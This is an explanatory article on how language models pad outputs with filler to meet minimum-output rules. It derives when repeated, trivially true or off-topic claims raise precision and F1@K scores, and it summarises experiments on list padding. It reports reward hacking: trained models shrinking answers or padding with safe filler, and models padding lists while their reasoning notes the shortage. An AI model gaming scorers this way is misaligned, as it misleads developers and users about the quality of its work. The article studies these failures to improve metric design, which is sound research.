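# Padding and filler as ways to meet minimum-output requirements

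## Why do designers require a minimum output, and what counts as filler?

Padding means adding content that takes little effort to produce so that an output reaches a required size or earns a higher score. Students do it when an essay has a word minimum. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many document-processing tools, do it when a user or software asks for a fixed number of items, or when developers score or train the model with a measure that rewards quantity. This content is called filler, and it counts towards the minimum but adds little or nothing to what the user wanted.

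Designers usually have a good reason for requiring a minimum output. If a measure checks only whether the content is correct, outputs with almost nothing in them get the top score. Designers add the minimum to prevent this.

### Precision, recall and the empty output

Precision is the share of output items that are correct, and recall is the share of wanted items that the output contains. Suppose a medical case report names ten medications and a program has to list them. One program returns eight names, six of them correct, so its precision is 6/8 (75%) and its recall is 6/10 (60%). A second program returns only the medication in the report's title, so its precision is 1/1 (100%) and its recall is 1/10 (10%). Ranking the programs by precision alone would favor the second, even though it missed nine of the ten medications.

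The precision of an empty list is 0/0, which is undefined, so somebody has to choose a value. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the function *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 with a warning by default. The user can change that to 1, or to "not a number", which drops the case from any average. A value of 1 gives an empty list a perfect score. Dropping the case lets a model return nothing on every hard document and still get a perfect average from the easy ones. The default of 0 penalizes only empty lists, so a model can still score 100% by returning one safe item.

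This matters more once the score becomes a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they trained a model for factual correctness alone, it learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts and no errors, and it is far easier to produce.

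Designers can measure recall as well when they have an answer key, but open questions don't have one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that gets nearly every statement right but omits how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A human reader notices the omission at once, but a program would need a complete list of what a good biography of Mary I contains, and nobody has such a list for every possible question. Designers therefore require a certain amount of output and use that amount as a proxy for recall.

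Rewarding coverage without precision can produce filler. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) studied models that answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. When the reward did not penalize unnecessary calls, the model reached 98.25% recall by making 18.33 calls per question, when 3.15 would have been enough. About half the calls were repeats, precision fell to 19.70%, and 97% of attempts used up their whole allowance of calls without giving an answer. Adding a precision term to the reward brought the count back to about 3. Designers need some pressure toward both coverage and precision, and filler becomes a problem because the pressure for quantity is crude.

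### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Most of these measures share a procedure that *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls decompose-then-verify. A language model first splits an answer into small statements, each with one piece of information. A second step looks for evidence on each statement and labels it supported or not. The score is the answer's precision, meaning the share of its statements that are supported.

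FActScore is the best-known example. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into "atomic facts" and checked the facts against Wikipedia. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. They acknowledge that the measure ignores recall and that a model may score higher by declining to answer or offering fewer facts. They recommend publishing the share of declined questions and the average number of facts alongside the score.

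Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the procedure to other kinds of text. Their extractor skips statements that nobody could check, such as advice or opinion, and their verifier uses web search results instead of Wikipedia, so "correct" means "supported by the search results". In a sample of 320 claims that human annotators checked, the search results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, and the metric counts them as unsupported, just like contradicted claims. A true claim that is too obscure for the search to confirm therefore lowers the model's score as much as a false one, which is a reason to prefer safe statements.

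### The forms a minimum takes

A minimum-output rule requires or rewards at least a certain amount of output, so that an empty or very short output does not score best. A hard minimum rejects any output shorter than k units, while a soft minimum only lowers its score.

The most direct hard minimum is a count in a data template. Software that extracts information from documents often gives the model a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and lists it expects back. The schema's "minItems" keyword sets the minimum length of a list, so a list with two entries violates "minItems: 3". In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) examined 9,542 real schemas and found that 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of strings or objects, and only 0.3% set two or more, so most designers who set a minimum only wanted to rule out an empty list. A training reward can also discourage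 empty output. *MMKG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to build knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), sets one reward component to 0 when the output is well-formed but empty.

The familiar way to regulate length is a word minimum in the prompt, but designers can also regulate it through the training data. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one more factual than the other. Deleting false statements makes an answer shorter, so the better answer in each pair tended to be the shorter one, and a model could learn to be brief instead of accurate. They therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. This removes the advantage of being short but doesn't set a minimum length, so it is a milder control than a word minimum.

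The code that Min (2023) released with FActScore also sets a soft minimum. It multiplies an answer's precision by a penalty that depends on the number of facts, n. The penalty is 1 when n is above a constant, gamma (10 by default), and exp(1 − gamma/n) otherwise. An answer with nine facts keeps about 90% of its score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with a single fact keeps about 0.01%. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, has a "brevity penalty" of the same exponential form for translations shorter than the reference. Min puts ten facts at roughly two sentences, so the penalty affects only very short answers. The program counts every fact it extracts toward n, whether or not the fact is supported. It also leaves answers with no facts out of the average, so a model scores higher if it gives no facts than if it gives only one true fact.

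Song and colleagues use a count-based recall term, which they take over from an earlier metric called SAFE. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, P its precision, and K a fixed target. Then

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this substitute for recall, so an answer needs both to score well. The score depends heavily on K, which Song and colleagues set for each domain to the median number of facts extracted from the answers of all the models they tested. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still scores long answers this way, but takes the median over supported claims and uses GPT-5 to check claims. In both versions, K reflects how much current models tend to write rather than how much a particular question needs, so a question with four facts worth telling gets the same K as one with forty.

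Some counting rewards have no target. Chen and colleagues call the number of supported claims in a response its "detail level", and their reward adds a bonus that grows with the logarithm of that number. They also smooth precision to F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The extra 1 prevents division by zero, but it also acts as a small soft minimum. An empty answer gets 0, while an answer whose claims are all supported gets 0.5 with one claim and 0.98 with fifty.

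Graphs, where the output is a set of nodes and the edges between them, have the same problem. If a method penalizes every edge that joins dissimilar nodes, a graph with no edges has the lowest penalty. *How to learn a graph from smooth signals* (2016) prevents this with a term based on the logarithm of each node's degree, meaning the total weight of its edges. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the degree approaches zero, so no acceptable solution leaves a node without an edge. *Maximizing graph probability under conditionally exponential models* (2014) suggests forcing the whole network to be connected to discard unwanted trivial solutions. This indirectly sets a minimum number of edges, since a connected graph on m nodes needs at least m − 1. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) uses a softer version, in which a model writes out its reasoning as a graph and gets a higher reward when the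 graph has fewer separate pieces.

### Five kinds of filler

None of these rules measures whether the extra output is worth having. The filler that satisfies a rule depends on what the rule counts, and the published cases fall into five kinds.

| Kind of filler | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or paraphrased duplicates | Adil Rami is a professional football player; he is part of a football squad; he is a player in a football league | Jiang and colleagues |
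| Obvious truths | The subject of a biography is a person, and breathes | Jiang and colleagues |
| True but off-topic claims | Facts about immigration law, in answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" | Chen and colleagues |
| Source text of the wrong kind | The sign-off "Thanks, Alan" in a list of the requests in an email | Barali and Paudel |
| Text with no claim at all | A comparison of the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape | Song and colleagues |

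A single answer can contain more than one kind of filler. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden which repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect precision, though it is both obvious and repetitive. Their CORE filter tries to remove both kinds of filler before the count. Duplicates don't always come from the model. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extractor could add three to the count, without telling the reader anything more, by turning a single statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

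Off-topic claims, or filler claims, are true and supported but do not address the question. Whether they raise a score depends on how the metric treats irrelevant claims, a design choice that is easy to overlook. In the human version of FActScore, annotators could label a fact "irrelevant", and the published percentages are consistent only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, where they lower the score. Some of these facts came from PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant that often copied in search results that had little to do with the person, even though it had no minimum to meet. SAFE had an automatic relevance check, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth verifying and added a good deal of cost, so VeriScore omits it. VeriScore therefore counts a correct sentence about immigration law as supported whatever the question was. Chen and colleagues describe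 the extreme case, a model that answers every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

Text that makes no claims helps meet a minimum word count but not a minimum number of verifiable claims. When Song and colleagues ran their extractor on model-written stories, it found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, or about one in a story of average length (34 sentences). The prompts had asked for stories, so this was not padding, but it shows that a text can be long and make very few verifiable claims.

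### Invented content, and the two reasons to pad

Filler differs from invented content in that invented content is false. A working verifier penalizes an invented medication but not a repeated one. But the distinction depends on what the verifier compares the output with. "Thanks, Alan" is an error if the standard is a list of the requests in the email, but it passes if the verifier only checks that each entry appears in the email. Barali and Paudel call entries like this grounded padding, as opposed to invented entries. One output can contain both filler and invented content. Barali and Paudel cite an experiment by Ivgi and colleagues (2024) in which models had to recall 25 facts when at most 10 existed, and the lists went from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetitions.

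That experiment is a case of forced padding, in which the source has too few items to meet the minimum. If a list must have k entries and the source has only n true items, no true item can fill the remaining k − n places, which Barali and Paudel call forced slots. The email in their example contains one request and the schema requires three, so two slots are forced. Even a perfect model can only fill them with something else, leave them empty and break the schema, or write "N/A".

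Voluntary padding happens when real items exist but are riskier or harder to produce than filler. Leon Wildes was an immigration attorney with a career of his own to describe, but the model answered with general law. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became rarer, and that for every model they tested, facts late in a biography were less accurate than facts near the start. A model that has used up its safe facts before reaching the required count is likely to get the next real one wrong, while a restatement of the first sentence is close to certain to pass. The scoring formula determines how good the odds must be before a real fact is worth attempting.

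An annotator can count the requests in an email and work out exactly how many extra slots the minimum forced the model to fill. Nobody knows how many true answers an open question has, so it is rarely possible to tell from a padded answer alone whether the model had no true answers left or still had some that weren't safe to give.

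## When does filler raise the score?

The simplest score is precision alone. Suppose an answer contains T items and S of them pass the check, so its precision is S/T. The writer adds one more item, which passes with probability q. The expected precision becomes (S + q)/(T + 1), and the change is

(S + q)/(T + 1) − S/T = (q − S/T)/(T + 1).

This is positive exactly when q is greater than S/T, so an extra item raises expected precision only if its chance of passing is higher than the answer's current precision. The item's topic and usefulness don't affect this condition. If an answer's precision is 90%, adding a useful claim that is 80% likely to pass lowers the expected score, while adding a useless claim that is 99% likely to pass raises it.

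### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and treats expected counts as actual counts. A user's question calls for five facts. A language model can attempt each one, and its chances of getting them right are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. It can also write any number of filler claims, each with a 0.99 chance of passing. The designer has set a hard minimum of five claims.

Without the minimum or filler, the 0.9 claim alone would give the highest precision. Adding the 0.8 claim lowers precision to 0.85, and each further claim lowers it again. The minimum is meant to solve this problem. Under the minimum, an honest answer includes all five facts, of which 3.5 are expected to be right, for a precision of 0.70. Five filler claims meet the same minimum with a precision of 0.99 but cover none of the wanted facts.

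A model can also mix the two. The table shows the results of replacing its claims with filler claims, starting with the least certain.

| Wanted claims | Filler claims | Precision | Share of wanted facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.99 | 0 |

Every swap raises precision and lowers coverage, but some swaps raise the score more than others. Replacing the 0.5 claim adds about 0.10, while replacing the 0.9 claim adds less than 0.02. If the designer subtracted 0.05 for each filler claim, the model would score highest by keeping its two surest facts and replacing the other three.

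Filler can also raise the score without replacing anything. If the model keeps all five wanted claims and adds 15 filler claims, the expected number that pass is 18.35 out of 20, and precision rises from 0.70 to about 0.92. The expected number of errors also rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.65, but errors make up a smaller share of the longer answer.

Long answers dilute errors in this way even when nobody has padded them on purpose. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, collected long model-written answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model falsify the most important fact in each. The answer to how many planets the solar system has, for example, was changed to nine. FActScore's precision fell by only about 5–7%. Where the question had a single right answer, the responses contained 22 claims on average, so one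 false claim lowers precision by about 4.5 points, even if it is the only claim the user asked about.

### How F1@K changes the condition

F1@K combines precision with count-based recall, min(S/K, 1). While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

The ordinary F1 score is twice the number of correct items, divided by the number of items returned plus the number wanted. F1@K has the same form, but replaces the number wanted with a fixed target, K.

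Adding a claim now raises the score when q exceeds S/(T + K), which is half the current score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the corresponding result for ordinary F1 in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated (items it rates at 70% are correct 70% of the time), the best cut-off for including an item is half the best achievable F1.

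With K = 20, the honest answer in the example has a precision of 0.70 and a count-based recall of 3.5/20, or 0.175, which gives an F1@K of 0.28. Another claim would therefore raise the expected score if it had more than a 14% chance of passing. Adding the 15 filler claims raises precision, count-based recall and F1@K to about 0.92, although the answer still covers the same 70% of the wanted facts. An answer with 20 filler claims and no wanted facts would score 0.99.

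The low threshold does some good. It never exceeds 0.5 below K, so a model no longer loses by attempting a fact it is only half sure of. The recall term also penalizes near-empty answers heavily. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five methods for training models to be more accurate. One of them, FAITH, produced biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The resulting model had the highest precision of all those compared, at 0.37, but its F1@K was only 0.04.

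Adding a filler claim to the honest answer raises the score more than adding a doubtful fact. The filler claim would add about 0.07 to F1@K, while another wanted fact with a 0.5 chance of being supported would add about 0.03. Guessing can also raise the score. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information about which items are correct maximizes F1 by accepting all of them. Similarly, a model whose claims are each 30% likely to be supported should keep writing until it has K supported claims, which takes about 67 claims for K = 20.

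Once S reaches K, count-based recall stays at 1 and F1@K depends only on precision, so adding a claim again raises the score only if q exceeds the current precision. Suppose the model adds 18 filler claims to the five wanted ones. It expects about 21 supported claims, which is more than K, and scores 0.962. Deleting the wanted claim that has a 0.5 chance of being supported now raises the score to 0.972, although including it raised the score up to K supported claims.

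A smaller K reduces the reward for filler but doesn't eliminate it. With K = 5, the honest answer scores 0.70, and the version with 15 filler claims scores 0.96. Changing K also changes the score of an identical answer. When Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies with different values of K, the average F1@K of an untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was 0.44 with K = 5, 0.37 with K = 20 and 0.33 with K = 29. Given the average at K = 20, a further claim in a typical biography would have needed only about a 19% chance of being correct to raise F1@K, compared with about 35% to raise precision. These figures are based on averages over many answers, so they only indicate the size of the gap.

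### Quantity is not coverage

Count-based recall measures how many supported claims an answer contains, while true recall measures how many of the wanted facts it covers. *LongRecall* (2025) formally defines true recall as the share of facts in a reference set that are covered by one or more of the answer's facts. An off-topic claim can add to S but not to true recall, because it covers nothing in the reference set. A repeated claim can also add to S but not to true recall, because each reference fact counts only once.

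Researchers' names for the count-based term can hide this difference. *Only Say What You Know* calls it "helpfulness", although with K = 20, twenty correct statements about immigration law would earn full marks in answer to any question. Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead, but this is still a count. Jiang and colleagues point out that more facts don't always mean better recall, even when none of the facts repeat each other.

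*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define a complete reference set for open-ended questions. But if someone can assemble source documents for a question, a language model can extract reference facts from them. Wanner and colleagues use such a set, and their results show a weakness in true recall, which weights every reference fact equally. An answer that lists the planets but never says how many there are still gets high recall. To address this, *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the reference facts by importance. Neither version of recall gives credit for filler such as immigration law in a biography.

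### Smoothed precision and the logarithmic bonus

Chen and colleagues' smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), scores an empty answer as 0, whereas ordinary precision leaves that score to the designer. The choice can greatly affect measured precision. FAITH's answers to general instructions contained 0.1 claims on average, and Amatya and colleagues measured its precision as 0.10 when they counted empty answers as 0 and 0.78 when they excluded them.

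With the smoothed version, adding a claim raises the score whenever q is greater than S/(T + 1). This threshold is always lower than the one for ordinary precision, and the gap is widest for short answers. After a first claim with a 0.9 chance of being correct, the next claim needs a chance above 0.9 to raise ordinary precision, but only above 0.45 to raise smoothed precision. If the model in the example adds its five wanted claims one at a time, from most to least certain, the score goes 0.45, 0.57, 0.60, 0.60, 0.58. The highest-scoring honest answer now has three or four claims instead of one.

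Smoothed precision does not exclude filler. T filler claims score 0.99 × T/(T + 1), which is 0.83 for five claims and 0.94 for twenty. Each additional filler claim raises the score, which approaches 0.99. Adding 15 filler claims to the five wanted ones raises the score from 0.58 to 0.87.

Amatya and colleagues note that the smoothed formula equals ordinary precision multiplied by T/(T + 1), so of two answers with the same precision, the longer one scores higher. This is true even when the separate bonus for detail is zero, as in the configuration that Chen and colleagues released. But the effect shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and going from 20 claims to 40 at the same precision raises the score by only about 2%. In answers of ordinary length, filler raises the score mainly by improving precision.

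The bonus for detail is λ·log(1 + S), and Chen and colleagues tested weights (λ) of 0.01 and 0.1. Unlike smoothed precision, the bonus doesn't depend on T and has no upper limit. Unsupported claims therefore don't reduce it, and any claim with some chance of passing raises its expected value. Each doubling of the number of supported claims adds about 0.69λ.

How much the bonus matters depends on its weight, λ, and the length of the answer. Adding 15 filler claims to the honest answer earns 0.29 more from smoothed precision and 0.15 more from the bonus at λ = 0.1, or 0.015 at λ = 0.01. Going from 50 filler claims to 100 adds only 0.01 to smoothed precision, but the bonus still adds 0.07 at λ = 0.1. Smoothed precision therefore strongly encourages a model to add its first dozen filler claims, and a heavily weighted logarithmic bonus encourages it to keep going.

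Chen and colleagues also add up to 0.1 for relevance, which an answer earns if a language model prefers it to a reference answer. In the example, this bonus is too small to make the best honest answer outscore filler. That answer scores 0.60 for smoothed precision and 0.70 with the full bonus, while three filler claims score 0.74 without it.

Amatya and colleagues found real answers of this kind when they repeated the training without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. By their calculation, the answer would have scored zero for relevance, but it scored 0.93 for smoothed precision, which requires at least 13 supported claims. Four other answers in their list drifted to subjects such as the Shaolin Temple and the origin of the name Alexandre, and scored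 between 0.67 and 0.84.

### When the list has more places than the source has items

In a forced slot, unlike in the cases above, the model can't write anything the user wanted, so comparing q with the current score doesn't help decide whether to add filler. The alternative to filler is a list shorter than the minimum, and if the software rejects that list, almost any filler is better than none.

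Suppose the source contains n true items and the list must have k entries, with k greater than n. At most n entries can match the answer list, so precision is at most n/k. A perfect extractor that finds one request in an email has a precision of 1/3 if it must return three entries and 1/5 if it must return five. Its true recall is 1 in both cases. Its F1 against the answer list is at most 2n/(n + k), which is 0.5 for one request and three entries. These limits come from the rule, however capable the model is. The only way to avoid them is to use a placeholder such as "N/A", if the software accepts it and the scorer doesn't count it as an entry.

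A checker without an answer list can overstate precision. In Barali and Paudel's email example, all three of the model's entries, including the sign-off, occur in the email. A program that tests only whether entries occur there gives a precision of 1, but the true precision is 1/3.

When Barali and Paudel showed models a minimum list length, just under half of the extra entries across the resulting lists passed a source check. If each extra entry in a three-item list with one true item had that chance of passing, the measured precision would average about 0.64, still nearly double the true precision of one third.

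The type of check also affects which filler lowers the score least. If entries are checked against an answer list, an invented entry and a copied sentence are equally wrong. If they are checked against the source text, an invented entry lowers precision by 1/k, but a copied sentence doesn't lower it. A source check therefore removes the reason to invent entries but not the reason to pad with copied sentences.

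### Filler is free when nobody checks its kind

All of these cases depend on the checker testing whether an item is true, or whether it occurs in the source, but not whether it is the kind of item requested. Filler then passes almost every time, so adding it raises precision whenever the rest of the answer contains errors.

The padded answer from the example has five wanted claims and 15 filler claims. A designer can treat the filler claims in three ways, and the score depends heavily on which one they choose.

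| Treatment of the 15 filler claims | Precision | F1@K with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as supported | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Leave them out of the count | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Count them as errors | 0.18 | 0.18 |

VeriScore counts irrelevant claims as supported. SAFE's relevance check, when it works, leaves them out, so filler doesn't change the score. Padding scores worse than stopping at five claims only if irrelevant claims count as errors. Counting them that way also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful, because a relevant claim wrongly labeled irrelevant then lowers the score.

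Some of the precision reported for ordinary models comes from claims that don't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims and found that precision fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general instructions for every model that wrote long answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any of the training they studied, fell from 0.35 to 0.28 on biographies and from 0.62 to 0.49 on the instructions. These falls overstate the effect, because the filter also removed relevant claims. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, they agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

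The same audit found errors in the support check that give filler a further advantage. On the claims where both researchers gave the same label, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The checker is much less likely to wrongly reject general knowledge about garden designers than an obscure fact about one of them.

A checker that looks at one claim at a time, testing only whether it is the kind requested, will accept the same fact twice. Catching duplicates requires comparing the claims with one another.

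### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas do not penalize length. In practice, systems limit output and users stop reading, and a designer can add an explicit length penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per claim, a model writing only filler under smoothed precision would score highest with nine claims. It would still score 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the best honest answer, so the penalty shortens the padding but does not make honesty the better choice.

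The calculation also assumes that the checker is the only judge. A person, or a language model that compares whole answers, may notice padding that a claim-by-claim count misses. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a judge preferred the untrained model's answers more often than those of a model trained on supported claims alone, even though the trained model's answers contained more supported claims. Such a judge changes the result only if its verdict counts for enough of the score, and in the example a relevance bonus of 0.1 was too small.

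Another assumption is that the model can estimate q accurately. If it misjudges which facts it is likely to get right, it will sometimes drop a good claim or keep a bad one. This favours filler, because even a model that estimates q poorly can recognize that "garden designers design gardens" is safe.

Finally, a model does not necessarily learn a strategy in training just because it would raise the reward. Amatya and colleagues trained a model on Chen and colleagues' reward for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, although more supported claims would have increased the reward.

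## What do models do when a list must hold more items than the source contains?

Barali and Paudel measured how often models fill required list items that the source can't supply, instead of leaving the list short or marking the gap. They did not train or reward the models for longer lists, so any padding came from the request alone.

For the email with one request, the prompt contained the instruction "List all the requests." and the schema with its minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, returned the request, the sign-off, and a remark that the accountants know the answer will be a guess. Barali and Paudel picked this email to illustrate the pattern, so the evidence for how common the pattern is comes from their experiment instead.

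### How the experiment worked

The models had to list items from 558 real documents, which came from nine annotated sets. Depending on the set, the items were action items in meetings, requests in emails, purchases on receipts, skills in job ads, tools and fields of knowledge in job ads, medications in case reports, features in reviews, people in Wikipedia sentences, or direct speech in novels. Each document contained zero to six true items.

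The original annotations supplied a first answer list for each document. Barali and Paudel then wrote counting rules for ambiguous cases, such as a request that the sender phrases twice. An AI assistant applied the rules, and one of the two researchers checked every decision by hand. The final count matches the original annotators' count for only 76% of the documents, but the main result is almost the same with either count.

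The number of entries requested, k, was 1, 3 or 5. In the "shown" condition, the model could read the minimum in the schema but was free to write anything. In the "enforced" condition, the prompt was identical, but the decoder (the software that chooses each next token from the model's probabilities) blocked every token that would break the schema, so the model couldn't close the list before it had k entries. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of reading the minimum from the effect of being unable to stop before reaching it.

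Barali and Paudel tested eight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. After a pilot on 60 documents, they publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis before the full run. Their main measure compares the lengths of two lists that the same model made from the same document, one with a minimum and one without. They call entries substantive if they are neither placeholders nor near-identical repeats. A list over-counts if it has more substantive entries than the document has true items.

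### How much a minimum lengthens the list

The table gives the share of lists that over-counted when k was 3 or 5 and the document had fewer than k true items.

| Model | No count | Minimum shown | Minimum enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30.9% | 24.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 55.1% | 60.4% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3% | 44.8% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% | 60.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
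| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 50.2% | 67.7% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 64.2% | 71.8% |
| All eight | 34.5% | 55.4% | 90.1% |

When the models were given a minimum they could have ignored, about one more list in five contained more items than the source. The average list grew by 0.62 entries (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78). The share of lists with exactly the minimum number of entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%, so the models treated the minimum as a target and didn't just write longer lists. They did not always reach it, and raising the minimum from 3 to 5 on the same document added only 0.61 entries on average.

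The 34.5% in the first column is ordinary extraction error, since nothing in that condition asked for more entries. To exclude this error, Barali and Paudel looked at cases where a model's list had the right length without a count. When they added a shown minimum, the models over-counted in 35.2% of those cases. Gemma 4 31B over-counted least without a count, but its rate rose more than any other model's. Evidently, a model that is good at finding the right number of items can still add wrong ones when the schema has room for them.

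The 90.1% rate under enforcement is less surprising, because the decoder makes a shorter list almost impossible. A model could still avoid over-counting by writing a placeholder or repeating an entry. Only 4.0% of the enforced lists had no surplus entries and used a placeholder or note to show that items were missing. The lower rate for gpt-oss-20b seems to come mostly from repeats, since 18.9% of its enforced lists had neither surplus substantive entries nor any sign that items were missing.

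The two smallest models are exceptions under the shown minimum. Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring code treated these outputs as empty lists, so its apparent improvement is a formatting failure. On the 622 pairs of outputs that a more lenient parser could read in both conditions, the minimum raised over-counting by 7.4 points. Qwen3.5-2B already listed about nine surplus entries per document without a count, and the further increase was too variable to distinguish from zero. Without the 0.8B model, over-counting rises from 35.0% to 59.8%, so the published average understates the effect on models that reliably produce a readable list.

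Larger models padded too. Barali and Paudel ran six more open-weight models on commercial hosting services and repeated three of the original eight there. In all nine runs, the models produced longer lists when shown a minimum. The increases ranged from 0.28 entries to 2.39, the latter from DeepSeek V3.2.

### Is the minimum responsible?

Any number in a schema might disturb a model, or a longer prompt might. Three comparisons test these explanations.

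When a document had at least k true items, showing the model the minimum didn't lengthen its lists, which were 0.15 entries shorter on average. The minimum therefore adds entries only when the document has too few true items.

Showing a maximum changes the prompt as much as showing a minimum does, but over-counting stayed at 35.7% with a maximum, close to the rate when the prompt gave no count. The maximum did shorten lists by 0.49 entries and raise the share of true items that the models missed from 17.0% to 20.9%.

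For the 105 documents with no true items, the minimum was one. Models listed at least one substantive entry in 34.9% of cases with no minimum, 42.3% when the minimum was shown, and 82.4% when it was enforced. With these models, a designer who enforces "at least one" to prevent incorrect empty answers would get a false entry from about four in five documents that have no true items.

### What goes into the extra places

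Most of the extra entries were grounded padding, meaning real text from the source that was the wrong kind of item. For example, for a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B returned the purchase followed by "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Under a shown minimum, an automatic matcher classified 62.9% of the extra entries as grounded padding, 7.5% as pieces of a true item that the model had split in two, and 29.5% as inventions. Under an enforced minimum, grounded padding rose to 79.6% and inventions fell to 9.9%.

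The invented share is the least reliable of these numbers. Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand and found that the matcher was correct for 98% of the entries it classified as true items, 85% of those it classified as the wrong kind, and only 69% of those it classified as invented. Correcting for this lowers the invented share under a shown minimum to 23.4%. The average also depends heavily on one weak model, Qwen3.5-2B, which produced about 40% of all surplus entries under a shown minimum, as calculated from the per-model averages. The comparable invented share for the hosted models, most of which are much larger, is only 5.6%, so padding from a stronger model is probably real text even more often.

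Grounded padding is hard to detect automatically. A developer can check whether each entry occurs in the source document, but 46.6% of all extra entries under a shown minimum pass. The check catches nearly all inventions, since only 0.6% of the entries that the matcher called invented pass, but it also rejects 19.4% of the true items because models sometimes change the wording when they copy. For meetings, where the models had to summarize each action item in a sentence, a word-for-word check can't separate good entries from bad ones.

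Enforcing a minimum improved recall in this experiment, mainly by repairing one small model's formatting. Across all the documents, recall was 0.83 with no count, 0.82 with a shown minimum and 0.91 with an enforced one, while precision fell from 0.39 to 0.35 under both kinds of minimum. Most of the gain in recall came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which missed 66.7% of true items with no count, largely because its outputs were unreadable, and only 15.6% when the decoder forced it to write a valid list. Among the other seven models, the average share missed fell from 9.9% to 7.6%, though for Ministral 3 14B it rose from 6.9% to 9.9%.

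### Thinking about the shortage doesn't prevent padding

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If padding came from carelessness, this should reduce it, because the model can first count the items in the source.

Thinking made Qwen3.5-9B over-count more often when it was shown a minimum. In Barali and Paudel's test, which used three random seeds, the rate rose from 43–47% without thinking to 81–83% with it. In 88–89% of the thinking texts that preceded an over-counting list, a phrase search found a remark that the document didn't have enough items. That figure is approximate because the search only looks for certain phrases and nobody read the texts by hand.

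The other two models changed less. Gemma 4 31B's lists did not get longer, although its over-count rate rose from 61.8% to 66.1%. Kimi K3's lists grew by a further 0.58 entries on the pilot documents, but its two runs also used different sampling temperatures. Thinking therefore doesn't always increase padding, but it didn't reduce padding for any of the three models.

### Is this only instruction following?

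The schema requires at least three entries, and the model returns three. Arguably, the model did what the developer told it to do and the developer is at fault. Instruction-following benchmarks commonly reward a model for meeting a stated count.

Barali and Paudel accept part of this objection. When an email contains one request, a model can't truthfully satisfy both "List all the requests" and "at least three entries", so they had to decide which should take priority. They chose the instruction to list all the requests, for three reasons. First, it concerns the document at hand, while developers usually write a schema once for thousands of documents they haven't seen. Second, a short list is correct, while a padded one is wrong but passes every format check. Third, if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. They add that their main measure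 doesn't depend on this choice, since it records how much the required number changes the list's length, whether or not the change is a fault.

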